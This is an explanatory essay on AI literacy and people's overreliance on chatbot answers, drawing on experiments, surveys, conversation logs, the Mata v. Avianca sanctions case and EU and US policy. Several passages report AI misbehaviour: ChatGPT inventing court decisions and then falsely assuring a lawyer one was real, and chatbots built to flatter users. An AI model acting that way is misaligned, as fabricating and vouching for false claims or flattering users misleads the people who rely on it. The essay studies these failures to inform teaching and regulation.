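| | Wrong answers in 100 | Share accepted | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Users take a lesson | 10 | 65% | 6.5 |
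| Developers halve the errors | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| Errors halve, users become less watchful | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Errors halve, users take the lesson | 5 | 65% | 3.25 |

The lesson would have to cut acceptance from 80% to 40% to match the effect of halving the errors. The Estonian text cut it from 56% to 49%, and that drop could be due to chance.

The lesson prevents 1.5 errors, but if it also makes people reject 2 more of the 90 right answers, they lose more right answers than they avoid wrong ones. The lesson may still be worthwhile when a mistake is expensive. The tenant's error cost her a month's rent, whereas needlessly checking a right answer against the lease would have taken her a minute.

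Less watchful users can cancel out only part of the gain from halving the errors. Even if they accepted everything, only 5 errors would get through. In general, suppose developers reduce the number of errors to a fraction $k$ of what it was, and users had been accepting a share $a$ of them. Fewer errors are then certain to get through if

$$k < a$$

In the example, $k$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 0.8. A loss of vigilance could cancel the whole gain only if users had previously caught at least half of the errors.

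Developers may not be able to halve the errors that matter to a particular person, though. A better model still wouldn't have the terms of the tenant's lease, but a better interface could prompt her to upload it or show her which clause to look for.

### Whether people stop looking when errors are rare

The rise in acceptance from 80% to 90% is an assumption, but several kinds of evidence suggest that people check less as errors become rarer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises older automation research in which people monitoring a reliable system checked it less as its failure rate fell. That research did not study people asking a chatbot for advice.

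*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) measured a related effect in people who label data, who missed the items they were looking for more often when those items were rarer. In one study, when 10% of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them. Combining several people's labels did not help at that rate, because a majority vote makes things worse when most people are wrong. Users of a chatbot that gets one answer in ten wrong would have the same proportion of errors to find, although judging an answer is a different task from labelling an item.

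In the most direct test, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Dell'Acqua's model predicts that people have less reason to make an effort as the AI improves, so a better AI can lead to worse decisions. According to an abstract published by the Innovation Growth Lab, recruiters with the better AI were indeed less accurate than those with the worse one, who spent longer on the résumés and were less likely to pick the AI's candidate automatically. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

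This is consistent with the rule above, because experienced recruiters are the most likely to have been catching errors. Suppose, hypothetically, that the worse AI is wrong on 25 of 100 résumés and an experienced recruiter catches half of these errors, so 12.5 get through. If the better AI is wrong on 15 and she stops checking, all 15 get through. People who were catching few errors lose less when they stop checking. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed about 80% of its wrong answers, so most of them would probably be better off with a more accurate one.

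Vigilance may also fade quickly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on their behalf. Some of the agent's work contained defects with no visible sign. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects when the task came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The paper calls this evidence suggestive, and 11 cases are too few to support a stronger claim. Participants who missed a defect were often very confident, and seeing the outcome of the previous round did not correct their confidence.

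The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* argues that a more capable system's mistakes are more convincing, so acceptance could rise even among people who check as carefully as before. None of these sources reports how much acceptance rises when a chatbot's error rate halves. An experiment could measure this by giving similar groups chatbots that are wrong on 20%, 10% and 2% of questions.

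### Lessons and redesigns side by side

Comparing the results of redesigns and lessons is risky because none of the four redesign experiments had a group that took a lesson, and none of the four main lesson experiments varied the interface. Cognitive forcing cut acceptance of wrong advice by 16 points and the Estonian lesson cut it by 7, but the first was tested on choosing ingredients and the second on maths puzzles. The Lahore traffic-light trial doesn't allow a comparison either, because every physician in it had taken the course.

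A direct comparison would need four groups: one given a lesson, one given a redesigned chatbot, one given both and one given neither. The group given both matters because the two remedies may depend on each other. In Kim's study, 61% of people never opened a source. A lesson could teach them to, but only if the chatbot provides sources, and adding links may change little for people who have never learned to use them. If so, experiments that tested each remedy alone could find almost no effect, and researchers might abandon both even though they would have worked together.

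## Surveys and records of everyday use

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the AI answers that people saw. Surveys and records of everyday use cover people's own tasks and the mistakes AI systems make on their own. But researchers often don't know which answers were wrong, and they can't randomly assign people to know more or less about AI.

### Knowing less and wanting AI more

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) report seven studies, which mostly found that people who know less about AI want to use it more. They also surveyed four groups about what they expected, and between 64% and 74% of each group predicted the opposite. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

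Tully and colleagues measured literacy mainly with tests that have right answers, which avoids the problems of self-rating. One test has 25 questions. The other has 17, generated with Claude and ChatGPT to match Long and Magerko's 17 competencies. What they call receptivity is a person's inclination to use AI, and they measured it differently from study to study:

- 234 undergraduates said how far they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submit its text as written). A student who got ten more of the 25 test questions right scored about half a point lower.
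- 401 online workers reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months. Those with lower test scores reported more use.
- 1,006 American adults said whether they would prefer a person or an AI to do five tasks, such as writing a funny story. Those with lower scores leaned more towards the AI.

A comparison of 27 countries gave a similar result. In countries with more AI expertise, fewer people agreed that AI products make life easier or do more good than harm.

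The proposed reason is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone who thinks a joke requires a sense of humour may feel awe when a machine produces one, whereas someone who knows about training data sees pattern matching. In line with this, people with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems magical". They were keener on AI even though they thought it less capable and feared it more. When the tasks did not seem to require human qualities, people with higher scores were keener on AI instead.

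Two studies tested the magic explanation directly. Among the 1,006 adults, the path through magical beliefs accounts for only 10% to 30% of the link. In a later study of 1,000 people, the path through magic and then awe accounts for at least half of the link, which was weaker in that study.

Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the data on the five kinds of tool and found that the result depends heavily on the tool. About two thirds of the online workers had used a writing assistant such as ChatGPT, but 65% to 78% had never used each of the other four (image generators, productivity tools, website designers and health apps). As test scores rose from very low to very high, the predicted share who had never used those other tools rose from 50% to 82%. For writing assistants, it rose only from 27% to 35%, and the link was not statistically significant.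 It became significant when Inouzhe Valdes used the original study's control variables, so the link for writing assistants appears weak and unstable.

Careless answering could produce the same pattern. Someone who clicks at random does badly on a knowledge test and also reports using obscure apps, while random answers about a popular tool look much like honest ones. Tully and colleagues screened people with an attention check and controlled for scores on a general knowledge test, which should remove some of this effect but perhaps not all.

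Even if the finding holds for every tool, being receptive to AI is different from relying on it. People who use a chatbot often may check every answer, and people who rarely use one may believe whatever it tells them. The student survey comes closest to measuring checking, because its fourth option was to have the chatbot write the assignment and then fact-check it, and its fifth was to submit the text unchecked. But the students were answering about a hypothetical assignment, and the averages don't show how many chose each option.

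Tully and colleagues warn companies that explaining AI may reduce its appeal. The study suggests that this loss of appeal may also be one reason why a lesson might make people warier of right and wrong answers alike, as the Estonian text may have done.

### Confidence and types of reliance

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 real examples of that use. For each example, participants said whether they had thought critically about the task and how much effort it took. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own ability reported more.

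Thinking less is sometimes reasonable. An office worker who asks a chatbot to alphabetize a list is right to be confident in the result and has little to think about. Lee and colleagues did not check the outputs, so they can't distinguish this worker from someone who skims a faulty contract summary. They also measured confidence, which may have little to do with AI literacy.

Participants' reasons for not thinking critically are more useful to a teacher. Some did not realise that the output needed scrutiny, some lacked time or did not see it as their job, and some could not improve an answer in a field they didn't know. A general lesson in AI literacy addresses the first problem but probably does little about the other two.

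Hossain, whose survey of 382 student writers is discussed in the section on frameworks, tried to separate careful from careless use by sorting students according to which of four sets of statements they agreed with most.

| Type | Typical statement | Share of students |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Verifies facts in AI text against authoritative sources | 34.3% |
| Instrumental | Uses AI to rephrase complex sentences | 30.9% |
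| Dialogic | Develops text with AI over several rounds of prompts | 30.4% |
| Dependent | Puts AI suggestions into drafts with minimal revision | 4.5% |

Students who rated their AI literacy higher were more likely to be strategic. According to Hossain, each extra point on the seven-point literacy scale cut the odds of being dependent rather than strategic to about a ninth. That overstates the effect, because the literacy score appears to average two parts, one on knowledge and judgement and one on past experience with AI, and the analysis already holds experience constant. With experience fixed, a student has to rate her knowledge and judgement two points higher to raise the average by one, so each point of knowledge and judgement cuts the odds to about a third. Both figures are rough because only 17 students were dependent.

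The questions about literacy and strategic use also overlap. One literacy statement is "I can detect errors and bias in AI-generated content", and one strategic-use statement is "I verify facts in AI-generated text against authoritative sources." A student who thinks of herself as careful will agree with both, whether or not she checks AI output in practice. The strategic group also includes students who refuse to use AI on principle, because the scale classified them as low-intensity strategic users.

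None of these surveys shows that AI literacy causes careful checking. In all of them, researchers questioned people once and relied on their descriptions of their own behaviour, so any difference between more and less AI-literate people could come from something else, such as education. In the study of online workers, for example, AI test scores had a correlation of 0.51 with general knowledge.

Careful checking might also lead to AI literacy. All 14 students Hossain interviewed had encountered fabricated material in AI answers, and they had mostly learned to verify answers through their own experiments rather than through teaching. One engineering student, who checked answers against his textbook, described the process as "trying to disprove it almost". A student who catches a chatbot inventing a source probably learns more about chatbots as a result, so her checking would raise her score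 on a literacy scale.

### What students did with ChatGPT's advice

Records of conversations show what people did without relying on self-reports. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied a tutoring programme at a private American university in autumn 2023. For half an hour, participants worked on quizzes in subjects such as chemistry and economics, with ChatGPT-4 in place of the fellow students who normally led the sessions. Of the 216 students assigned to use it, 182 did so at least once, producing 315 attempts, each consisting of one student's conversation about one problem.

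The researchers gave each attempt four yes-or-no labels: whether ChatGPT's replies were correct, whether they addressed what the student asked, whether the student followed them, and whether the final answer was right. They counted every wrong reply as failing to address the question, which leaves twelve combinations. The table rearranges their counts.

| ChatGPT's replies | Followed, right answer | Followed, wrong answer | Not followed, right answer | Not followed, wrong answer | Total |
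|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 65 | 66 | 35 | 46 | 212 |
| Correct but irrelevant | 1 | 1 | 6 | 39 | 47 |
| Wrong | 17 | 13 | 9 | 17 | 56 |

In the 46 attempts at the end of the first row (14.6% of all attempts), students ignored good advice and got the problem wrong. Zheng and colleagues call this "inappropriate self-reliance". In another 35 attempts, students ignored good advice but still solved the problem. Altogether, they ignored it in 81 of the 212 attempts where it was available, or 38%.

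The label "inappropriate reliance" covers 14 attempts. In 13, a student followed wrong advice to a wrong answer, and in one, a student followed advice that was correct but beside the point. (A note in the paper gives the second figure as 46, but the categories add up to 315 only if it is one.) Since 46 is far more than 14, the researchers conclude that the students did not rely on ChatGPT too much.

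That comparison is misleading because ChatGPT gave good advice almost four times as often as wrong advice, so students had many more chances to ignore good advice than to follow wrong advice. Students made the two mistakes at about the same rate, since ignoring good advice led to a wrong answer in 22% of the attempts where the advice was good, and following wrong advice did so in 23% of the attempts where it was wrong.

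Students followed 62% of the good advice and 54% of the wrong advice. This discernment of about 8 percentage points could easily be due to chance, because only 56 replies were wrong. The labels add more uncertainty. GPT-4o assigned the first three labels after human experts had labelled 30 examples, and it agreed with the experts on more than 85% of the examples held back for testing. In 17 of the 30 attempts where students followed "wrong" advice, they still got the right answer, which suggests that some of that advice was mislabelled or wrong only in a detail.

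In the largest group, 66 attempts, students followed good advice and still got the problem wrong. One student asked for the formula linking heat and entropy and received the correct one, but divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently because the temperature was still in degrees Celsius and the formula needs kelvin. The student needed to know some physics or ask a fuller question, and checking ChatGPT's formula would not have helped. This kind of failure does not appear in experiments where people only accept or reject an answer.

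The setting probably made students less inclined to use ChatGPT. It was new to many of them, they were used to human tutors, and nearly half tried it on only one problem. Students who now use chatbots every day may follow them more readily.

### Checking that leaves a trace

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) uses a larger record, 9,830 conversations with the company's Claude chatbot, taken from its own logs for one week in January 2026. An AI model judged whether each conversation contained any of 11 behaviours, three of which concern evaluating what Claude produced. The second and third columns separate conversations in which Claude made something, such as a document or a piece of code, from the rest.

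| Behaviour | All conversations | Claude made a document, code or similar | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies context that Claude may be missing | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questions reasoning that doesn't hold up | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Checks facts and claims that matter | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |

People gave more instructions when they wanted a finished product, but evaluated the result less in the conversation. Anthropic suggests that polished work may look as if it needs no checking. It also gives less worrying explanations, including that facts matter less in some of these tasks, such as laying out a screen, and that people test code by running it.

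The index can only count what people type. If the tenant had found the right notice period in her lease, the log would have looked the same as if she had believed the chatbot. Thirteen of the 24 behaviours in the framework behind the index happen outside the chat, including thinking about the consequences of sharing an AI's output. Anthropic says these 13 are arguably among the most consequential. The true share of people who check facts could therefore be much higher than 8.7%.

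Other features of the sample bias the results in the opposite direction. It excludes brief exchanges, so it would leave out a tenant who asked one question, got one answer and closed the window. Anthropic also expects its users to be early adopters who are comfortable with AI. The index can't measure appropriate reliance, because nobody judged whether Claude's answers were right. A fact-check counts the same whether it caught an error or confirmed a true statement.

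The strongest pattern is that people who kept refining an answer also questioned it more. They challenged Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations, compared with 3.2% when people didn't refine. Anthropic advises users to keep the conversation going, but the data can't show that following this advice would make people question answers more. A longer conversation gives people more opportunities to object, and people with a difficult task have more reason both to refine and to object.

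### Invented cases in court

Some failures to check AI outputs become public, and the best documented are court filings that cite decisions an AI system made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of rulings in which a judge found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It had passed 500 entries by November 2025. The entries come from many countries and involve both lawyers and people who represented themselves.

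*Mata v. Avianca* made the problem famous. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a serving cart had injured his knee during a flight, and Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the case as filed too late. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer with about 30 years' experience, used ChatGPT to research a reply. The reply he drafted cited several court decisions that did not exist, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it without looking them up.

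Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find the decisions, and the judge ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. Mata's lawyers filed what looked like extracts, which ChatGPT had also written. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that the case was real and could be found in standard legal databases. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He especially criticized them for standing by the decisions after others had questioned them.

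Schwartz did try to check the cases, but he did so by asking ChatGPT, which had invented them. He told the court he had not understood that it could do this. AI literacy lessons seem best suited to preventing this kind of error, since the fact he was missing could be taught in a sentence. LoDuca, by contrast, trusted a colleague, and knowing how language models work would have helped him only if he had known that Schwartz had used one.

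Lawyers have had much less excuse since the case made headlines, yet judges keep finding invented citations. This may be because knowing about the problem doesn't make people check, or because far more lawyers now use AI, even if most of them check properly. The database can't distinguish these possibilities because it counts only failures. Nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI and checked properly, so nobody can calculate a failure rate.

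As a hypothetical example, suppose lawyers prepare 2,000 filings with AI in one year and judges catch invented citations in 20 of them. The next year lawyers prepare 10,000, and judges catch 40. The rate has fallen from 1% to 0.4%, but newspapers would report a growing crisis because the count has doubled. The count also misses some cases, and it depends on how hard people look. A judge who has read about Mata's lawyers is more likely to look up an unfamiliar citation, so the count could rise even if lawyers made no more mistakes.

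Courts are also unusually good at exposing this error, because opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every citation and can confirm whether a decision exists. An AI-written business report with an invented figure has no opposing party to check it, so counts of court cases are weak evidence of how often other professionals make the same mistake.

### Where the records and the experiments differ

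Both everyday records and laboratory experiments show that people often accept wrong answers. The American students followed 54% of ChatGPT's wrong advice. That is close to the 56% of wrong solutions that the Estonian pupils accepted without a lesson, but lower than the roughly 80% that people followed in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. The students' figure matters because ChatGPT made those mistakes on its own, in about one reply in six.

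The studies differ on how often people follow right answers. People who consulted the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's study followed 93% of its right answers, while the students followed 62%. Some of the gap must come from how the studies counted. In the laboratory, people chose to consult a chatbot that gave a complete answer, but the students had to use ChatGPT for the session and often got a formula or a definition that they still had to apply. Even so, if ordinary users ignore close to a third of good advice, a lesson that makes them warier could do more harm than the experiments suggest.

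The evidence also conflicts on what AI-literate people do. Hossain's more literate students said they were more careful, but in Fernandes and colleagues' study, people who rated their literacy higher judged their own results less accurately. Both findings could be true, because someone can check every date in an essay and still overestimate how good the essay is.

Schwartz's three decades in law did not protect him, much as long experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. He did not look the decisions up even though his reputation and a client's case were at stake, which bears on the worry that laboratory participants are careless because they have nothing to lose. But his case is on record because he failed, and the record would not include a lawyer who looked up the same citations and deleted them.

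## Whether teaching users shifts responsibility away from developers

The judge in Mata's case fined Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm over the court decisions ChatGPT had invented. OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, was not a party to the case. Few people would call that unfair, since lawyers vouch for what they file. But the tenant who trusted a chatbot about her notice period had not vouched for anything. Some critics think that teaching people like her to check answers helps AI companies avoid blame.

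### The argument

Their objection runs roughly like this:

1. Developers create the errors, and they also choose the tone and design that make people believe them.
2. A developer can correct a fault once for everyone, while each user has to guard against it in every answer.
3. Literacy campaigns therefore ask millions of people to make up for faults that a few companies could fix, and people with time and schooling will manage this best.
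4. When someone comes to harm, the company can reply that she should have known to check.

A rough calculation shows why critics want developers to fix a fault once. If 10 million people each spend two minutes a week checking for one kind of error, they spend about 330,000 hours every week. A hundred engineers working on a fix for a year would spend about 180,000 hours in total. The comparison only works if engineers know how to fix the error, and for some errors they don't.

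In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) described a woman who developed psychosis in connection with her use of a chatbot. They suggested that seeing chatbots as superhuman or god-like might be a risk factor, and that better AI literacy might help prevent such cases. In *AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility*, a letter to the same journal, Jutla (2026) objected that companies encourage people to see chatbots this way. Companies use conversational interfaces even though researchers have known since the 1960s program ELIZA how easily these suggest a mind behind the words. Their executives promise PhD-level expertise and, soon, systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners. Jutla added that companies profit from this view, because someone who treats a chatbot as an oracle is more likely to pay for a subscription.

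The woman had extensive experience with language models and understood well how they work, but this knowledge did not protect her. One case of serious illness is a poor guide to whether a lesson would help someone with a question about her lease. Still, it counts against the simplest kind of literacy teaching, which explains how a model works and leaves people to draw their own conclusions.

Dingemanse (2026), in *Interactional foundations for critical AI literacies*, makes a similar diagnosis but reaches a different conclusion. He argues that fluent output, overconfidence and interactive design exploit the habits people use to make sense of conversation, and that researchers find the result as hard to resist as anyone else. He therefore proposes teaching people how human conversation works, so that they can notice when a machine's design exploits those habits.

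The claim about time and schooling is plausible but has less direct evidence. The Russell Group, an association of research-intensive British universities, set out principles on generative AI that cover privacy, bias, misinformation, plagiarism, exploitation and more. Beetham, in *Who pays for 'authenticity'?*, remarks drily that we must hope generative AI is freeing up enough time for everyone to study all this. GCDI's *Thoughts on Situating AI Literacy*, from a digital research group at the City University of New York, points out that people in higher education, who write most of these lists, are a small part of the public that uses the technology. The tenant may have no university to teach her and no employer to pay for a course.

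Some critics object to the idea that users have a knowledge deficit. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Training Is Built on a Model That Failed*, compares AI literacy to an approach in science communication that treated the public as lacking knowledge that experts should supply, which researchers in that field have since discredited. O'Byrne, more mildly, wants to know where people's interactions with AI break down, and what time and institutional support they would need, before anyone labels them illiterate. The tenant, for example, knew how to read a lease, so illiteracy would not explain why she left it in the drawer.

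### Moral crumple zones

Critics who worry that training users gives companies an excuse often draw on the idea of a "moral crumple zone", which comes from research on accidents. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The name refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

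One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and let cooling water drain out of the reactor. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. But no instrument in the control room directly showed the reactor's water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also put off repairing a pipe that had given trouble for weeks. Newspapers blamed human error. The official inquiry also described systemic problems, but it concluded that without human failures the accident would have been minor.

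Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Federal investigators faulted the driver for looking at her phone, but they also faulted Uber for doing too little about the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to stop paying attention. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

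AI literacy training could make workers easier to blame without giving them any more control. Suppose a housing office expects a clerk to approve 60 AI-drafted letters an hour. She has taken a course and knows she should compare each letter with the tenant's file, but this takes four minutes and she has one minute per letter. When a wrong letter goes out, her employer can produce her certificate to show that she knew to check it.

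Some certificates prove very little. Belshaw's *AI Literacy without power analysis is just compliance training* quotes O'Hagan, who finished all five certification courses from MagicSchool, a maker of AI tools for teachers, in under 15 minutes without ever opening the product. A school that relied on such a certificate to show that its staff could supervise the tool would be protecting only itself.

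Blame can also make checking harder. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) reports that nearly half of American workers hide their use of AI to avoid being judged for it. A colleague who doesn't know that a chatbot wrote a document has less reason to look up its sources, which LoDuca did not do.

However, the idea applies only to people with little control, and the tenant had plenty, because nothing stopped her from opening the drawer. Training can also increase a person's control if she has the time to check and the authority to reject the errors she finds. The housing clerk would be in a much better position with the same course and a workload of 15 letters an hour.

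### Individual and system-level policy

Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, make the general case that policies aimed at individuals can get in the way of reform. Both are behavioural scientists who had spent about two decades designing such policies. The "i-frame" treats a social problem as a matter of individuals' thoughts and behaviour, while the "s-frame" treats it as a matter of the rules and institutions people live under. A lesson on checking chatbot answers belongs to the i-frame, and a law that makes developers pay for errors belongs to the s-frame.

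They give two main reasons for their change of mind. One is that interventions aimed at individuals have small effects. Two American government units ran 126 trials of "nudges", covering 23 million people, and the average effect was 1.4%, compared with 8.7% for nudges reported in academic journals. Selective publication explains about 70% of the difference. The evidence on AI lessons comes mostly from small published studies, so it may also overstate their effects.

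Their other reason is that companies find the i-frame useful. In their analogy, a slum landlord wants tenants to blame illness on poor hand-washing. If a well-meaning scientist then handed out soap, the campaign for decent housing would lose momentum. Jutla says the gambling industry did much the same, steering research and policy towards individual problem gamblers and away from its own practices.

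Critics replied that behavioural scientists mostly intended nudges to improve ordinary regulation rather than replace it, and that the distinction between individual and system is hard to draw. Chater and Loewenstein had already accepted that the boundary is not always clear. A school curriculum, for example, teaches individuals but changes an institution.

One critic, Hertwig, recommended "boosts", which build people's own skills, and AI literacy teaching fits that description quite well. In their reply to the critics, *Where next for behavioral public policy?* (2023), Chater and Loewenstein doubt that such targeted lessons do much to change behaviour. But they think education in general is hugely important, because educated citizens are more likely to support and vote for wise policies. Their view still leaves a role for AI literacy, though more in preparing people to vote than in teaching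 them to check answers.

The same reply gives two reasons why social problems persist. People may want to solve a problem but not know how, or somebody may benefit from it and block the solution. Both seem to apply to AI developers. They probably gain from removing factual errors, which embarrass them and drive customers away. They have less to gain from making a chatbot less flattering, and some users resist that change, as OpenAI found when people complained that GPT-5 was less agreeable than its predecessor. If so, the danger that lessons distract from reform is greater for persuasive design than for wrong answers, which market pressure already pushes companies to reduce.

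### Does literacy displace reform?

So far this only shows that displacement is possible. Most of the experiments that test it concern climate policy.

The evidence for displacement comes partly from experiments in which Loewenstein, Hagmann and Ho asked people whether they would introduce a carbon tax. Support was 70% when the tax was the only option and 55% when people could also choose a mild measure that signed households up for green energy by default. A repeat found a smaller drop, from 72% to 63%, which was not quite statistically significant. In another experiment, support fell from 45% to 26% when the green default was offered, but not when the mild measure concerned pensions. This suggests that people saw the green default as a substitute for the tax. Chater and Loewenstein also cite a field study in Japan, in which households that had to report their own energy savings became less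 supportive of a carbon tax.

Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, found no such effect. They showed people in Iran and Australia lists of climate measures, some mostly individual actions such as lifestyle changes and others mostly government policies. Whichever list people saw, they supported government policies and held the government more responsible than individuals. In a stronger test, 625 Australians saw only one kind of measure or none, and the researchers again found no drop in support for government policies.

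That experiment had about 200 people in each group. It would probably have detected an effect as large as the average in the carbon tax experiments, about 0.3 standard deviations, but could easily have missed an effect half that size. The tasks also differed. Loewenstein's participants chose policies with a cheap alternative available, which resembles a legislator's position. Ghasemi's rated policies after reading about others, which is closer to the position of a member of the public who has heard about an awareness campaign.

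Other results are also mixed. Chater and Loewenstein cite a meta-analysis in which taking environmental action slightly reduced people's support for policy. Ghasemi and colleagues cite a study in which recalling past environmental actions at first reduced support for a carbon tax, but the effect reversed when people thought about how those actions fitted their values. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* argues that individual action and policy are not in opposition, since individuals also elect and lobby policymakers.

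Findings about carbon taxes may not apply to chatbots. So far, the evidence from AI policy mainly shows that literacy campaigns and rules for developers exist side by side, which could be true whether or not the campaigns shift responsibility away from developers. Researchers could test this with an inexpensive survey asking 1,500 people whether developers should pay for losses caused by their chatbots' errors. Before the question, one third would read about a national AI literacy programme, one third would read the same text plus a sentence saying that short lessons have had small effects, and one third would read about something unrelated.

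The group with the extra sentence matters because, in the carbon tax experiments, support for the tax was 72% among people who learned that the green default would achieve little, compared with 60% among those who were not told. Both groups liked the default equally. If the same holds for AI, schools can limit displacement by being honest about what their lessons achieve.

Displacement could also happen without anyone changing their opinion. Chater and Loewenstein point out that officials have limited time and researchers have limited funds. They also note that the standard of evidence favours individual measures, because a researcher can assign half a class to a workshop but can't assign half a country to a liability law. This bias is less of a problem for AI than for most subjects, because a company can give a redesigned chatbot to half its users, and the experiments on sources and cognitive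 forcing show that academics can run small versions of such tests.

### Three replies

Defenders of literacy teaching can argue that some errors depend on facts only the user has. No improvement to a model would tell it what a tenant's lease says, or that a visitor's child is vegetarian when a pupil is planning the visit. This is a good reply, but a limited one, because developers can do a lot to make users realise that context is missing. A chatbot could ask what the lease says before it answers, and the tenant would then only need to find the page.

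Informed users can also demand better systems, but whether they will depends on what their lessons cover. The AILit Framework has pupils examine how companies' interests shape AI systems, which might prepare them to make such demands. O'Hagan, quoted by Belshaw, complains that much teaching trains students to use the tools and not to challenge them. She wants pupils to ask who funds a tool, who sets its limits and who benefits.

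Demand from users may not push companies in the right direction either. In the cognitive forcing experiment, the designs that did most to reduce overreliance got the least favourable ratings. If customers leave a chatbot that asks awkward questions for one that flatters them, companies that follow demand will build the flattering one. Informed citizens would avoid this problem by voting for rules that cover every company, which is roughly the role Chater and Loewenstein see for education.

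The remaining reply is that nobody has to choose between teaching users and work by developers, because bidirectional alignment calls for both. This is hard to dispute as an ideal, but it does not much help a minister who has money for one programme and time for one bill.

How to divide a limited budget depends partly on the number of users. Suppose a redesign costs £2 million and a lesson costs £20 per person, and each prevents one costly mistake per user. With $N$ users, the lesson is cheaper when

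$$20N < 2{,}000{,}000, \quad \text{that is, when } N < 100{,}000$$

A redesign costs about the same however many people use the product, while training costs more with every learner. Redesign is clearly the better choice for a public chatbot with millions of users. But if only 200 clerks in one council use a program and training them costs £4,000 (both figures are invented), a redesign would not be worth the money. So the claim that developers can fix a fault once for everyone is strongest for the products with the most users.

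Money for schools' AI lessons and money for developers' engineers come from mostly separate budgets, so cancelling the lessons would not give OpenAI more to spend on engineering. Lessons and regulation do compete for the attention of legislators and journalists, and over whether courts will hold a warned user solely responsible for harm. A government could therefore fund both, as long as it does not treat the lessons as a reason to postpone regulation.

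According to Chater and Loewenstein, the measures known to reduce smoking were taxes and bans combined with large information campaigns. Tobacco companies fought these measures for decades. Few people now think that telling the public about lung cancer excused the companies, and doing so probably helped win votes for the taxes.

### How European law divides the duties

Laws show how governments have divided responsibility. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, separates providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, from deployers, who use them in their work. Article 4 required both to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI systems for them. They had to consider what these people already knew and whom the system would affect.

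Article 4 therefore puts the duty on organisations, not the tenant. It also does not help her, because she uses the chatbot at home and is neither a company's employee nor a deployer in the Act's sense. This is a sensible answer to the worry that literacy burdens ordinary people, but it leaves people who use chatbots at home, the largest group of users, to teach themselves.

Companies complained that the duty was vague. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, that would have governments and the Commission encourage literacy instead of requiring it from organisations. Organisations still have a duty, which the think tank interface describes as taking measures to support their staff's AI literacy. This sounds easier than ensuring a sufficient level of literacy, because an employer who pays for a course has supported literacy even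 if the staff learned nothing.

Developers have more of the responsibility for systems that the Act calls high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 9 requires providers to first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control the risks that remain, and then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. This order puts training last, as critics of AI literacy want.

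Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, and to disregard or override that output. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the housing clerk's system were high-risk, her employer could not comply by giving her a training certificate without the power to reject a letter.

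The provision's weak point is the word "aware". The physicians in Lahore who had taken a course covering AI errors still scored lower when some of the AI's advice was faulty. A provider might satisfy the text by displaying a reminder about automation bias, without changing what anyone does. The traffic light in the third Lahore trial would serve the provision's purpose better, since it shows people which answers to doubt.

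The Act's timetable also gives the critics some support, because the literacy duty applied from February 2025, well before the rules for high-risk systems. However, developers faced restrictions from the same day, when the Act's bans on certain practices, including some manipulative techniques, took effect.

### An American order

In the United States, by contrast, the White House issued an executive order in April 2025 called "Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth". It set up a task force on AI education and directed it to seek partnerships with AI companies, universities and others to produce teaching materials. Waltzer (2025), in *Critical AI Literacy Interest Group Roundup, April 25, 2025*, a newsletter for university teachers, expected the order to have a large effect on American education and noted that some critical scholars were already objecting to the idea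 of AI literacy itself. In 2026 the Department of Labor released an AI literacy framework for workers, which GCDI discusses.

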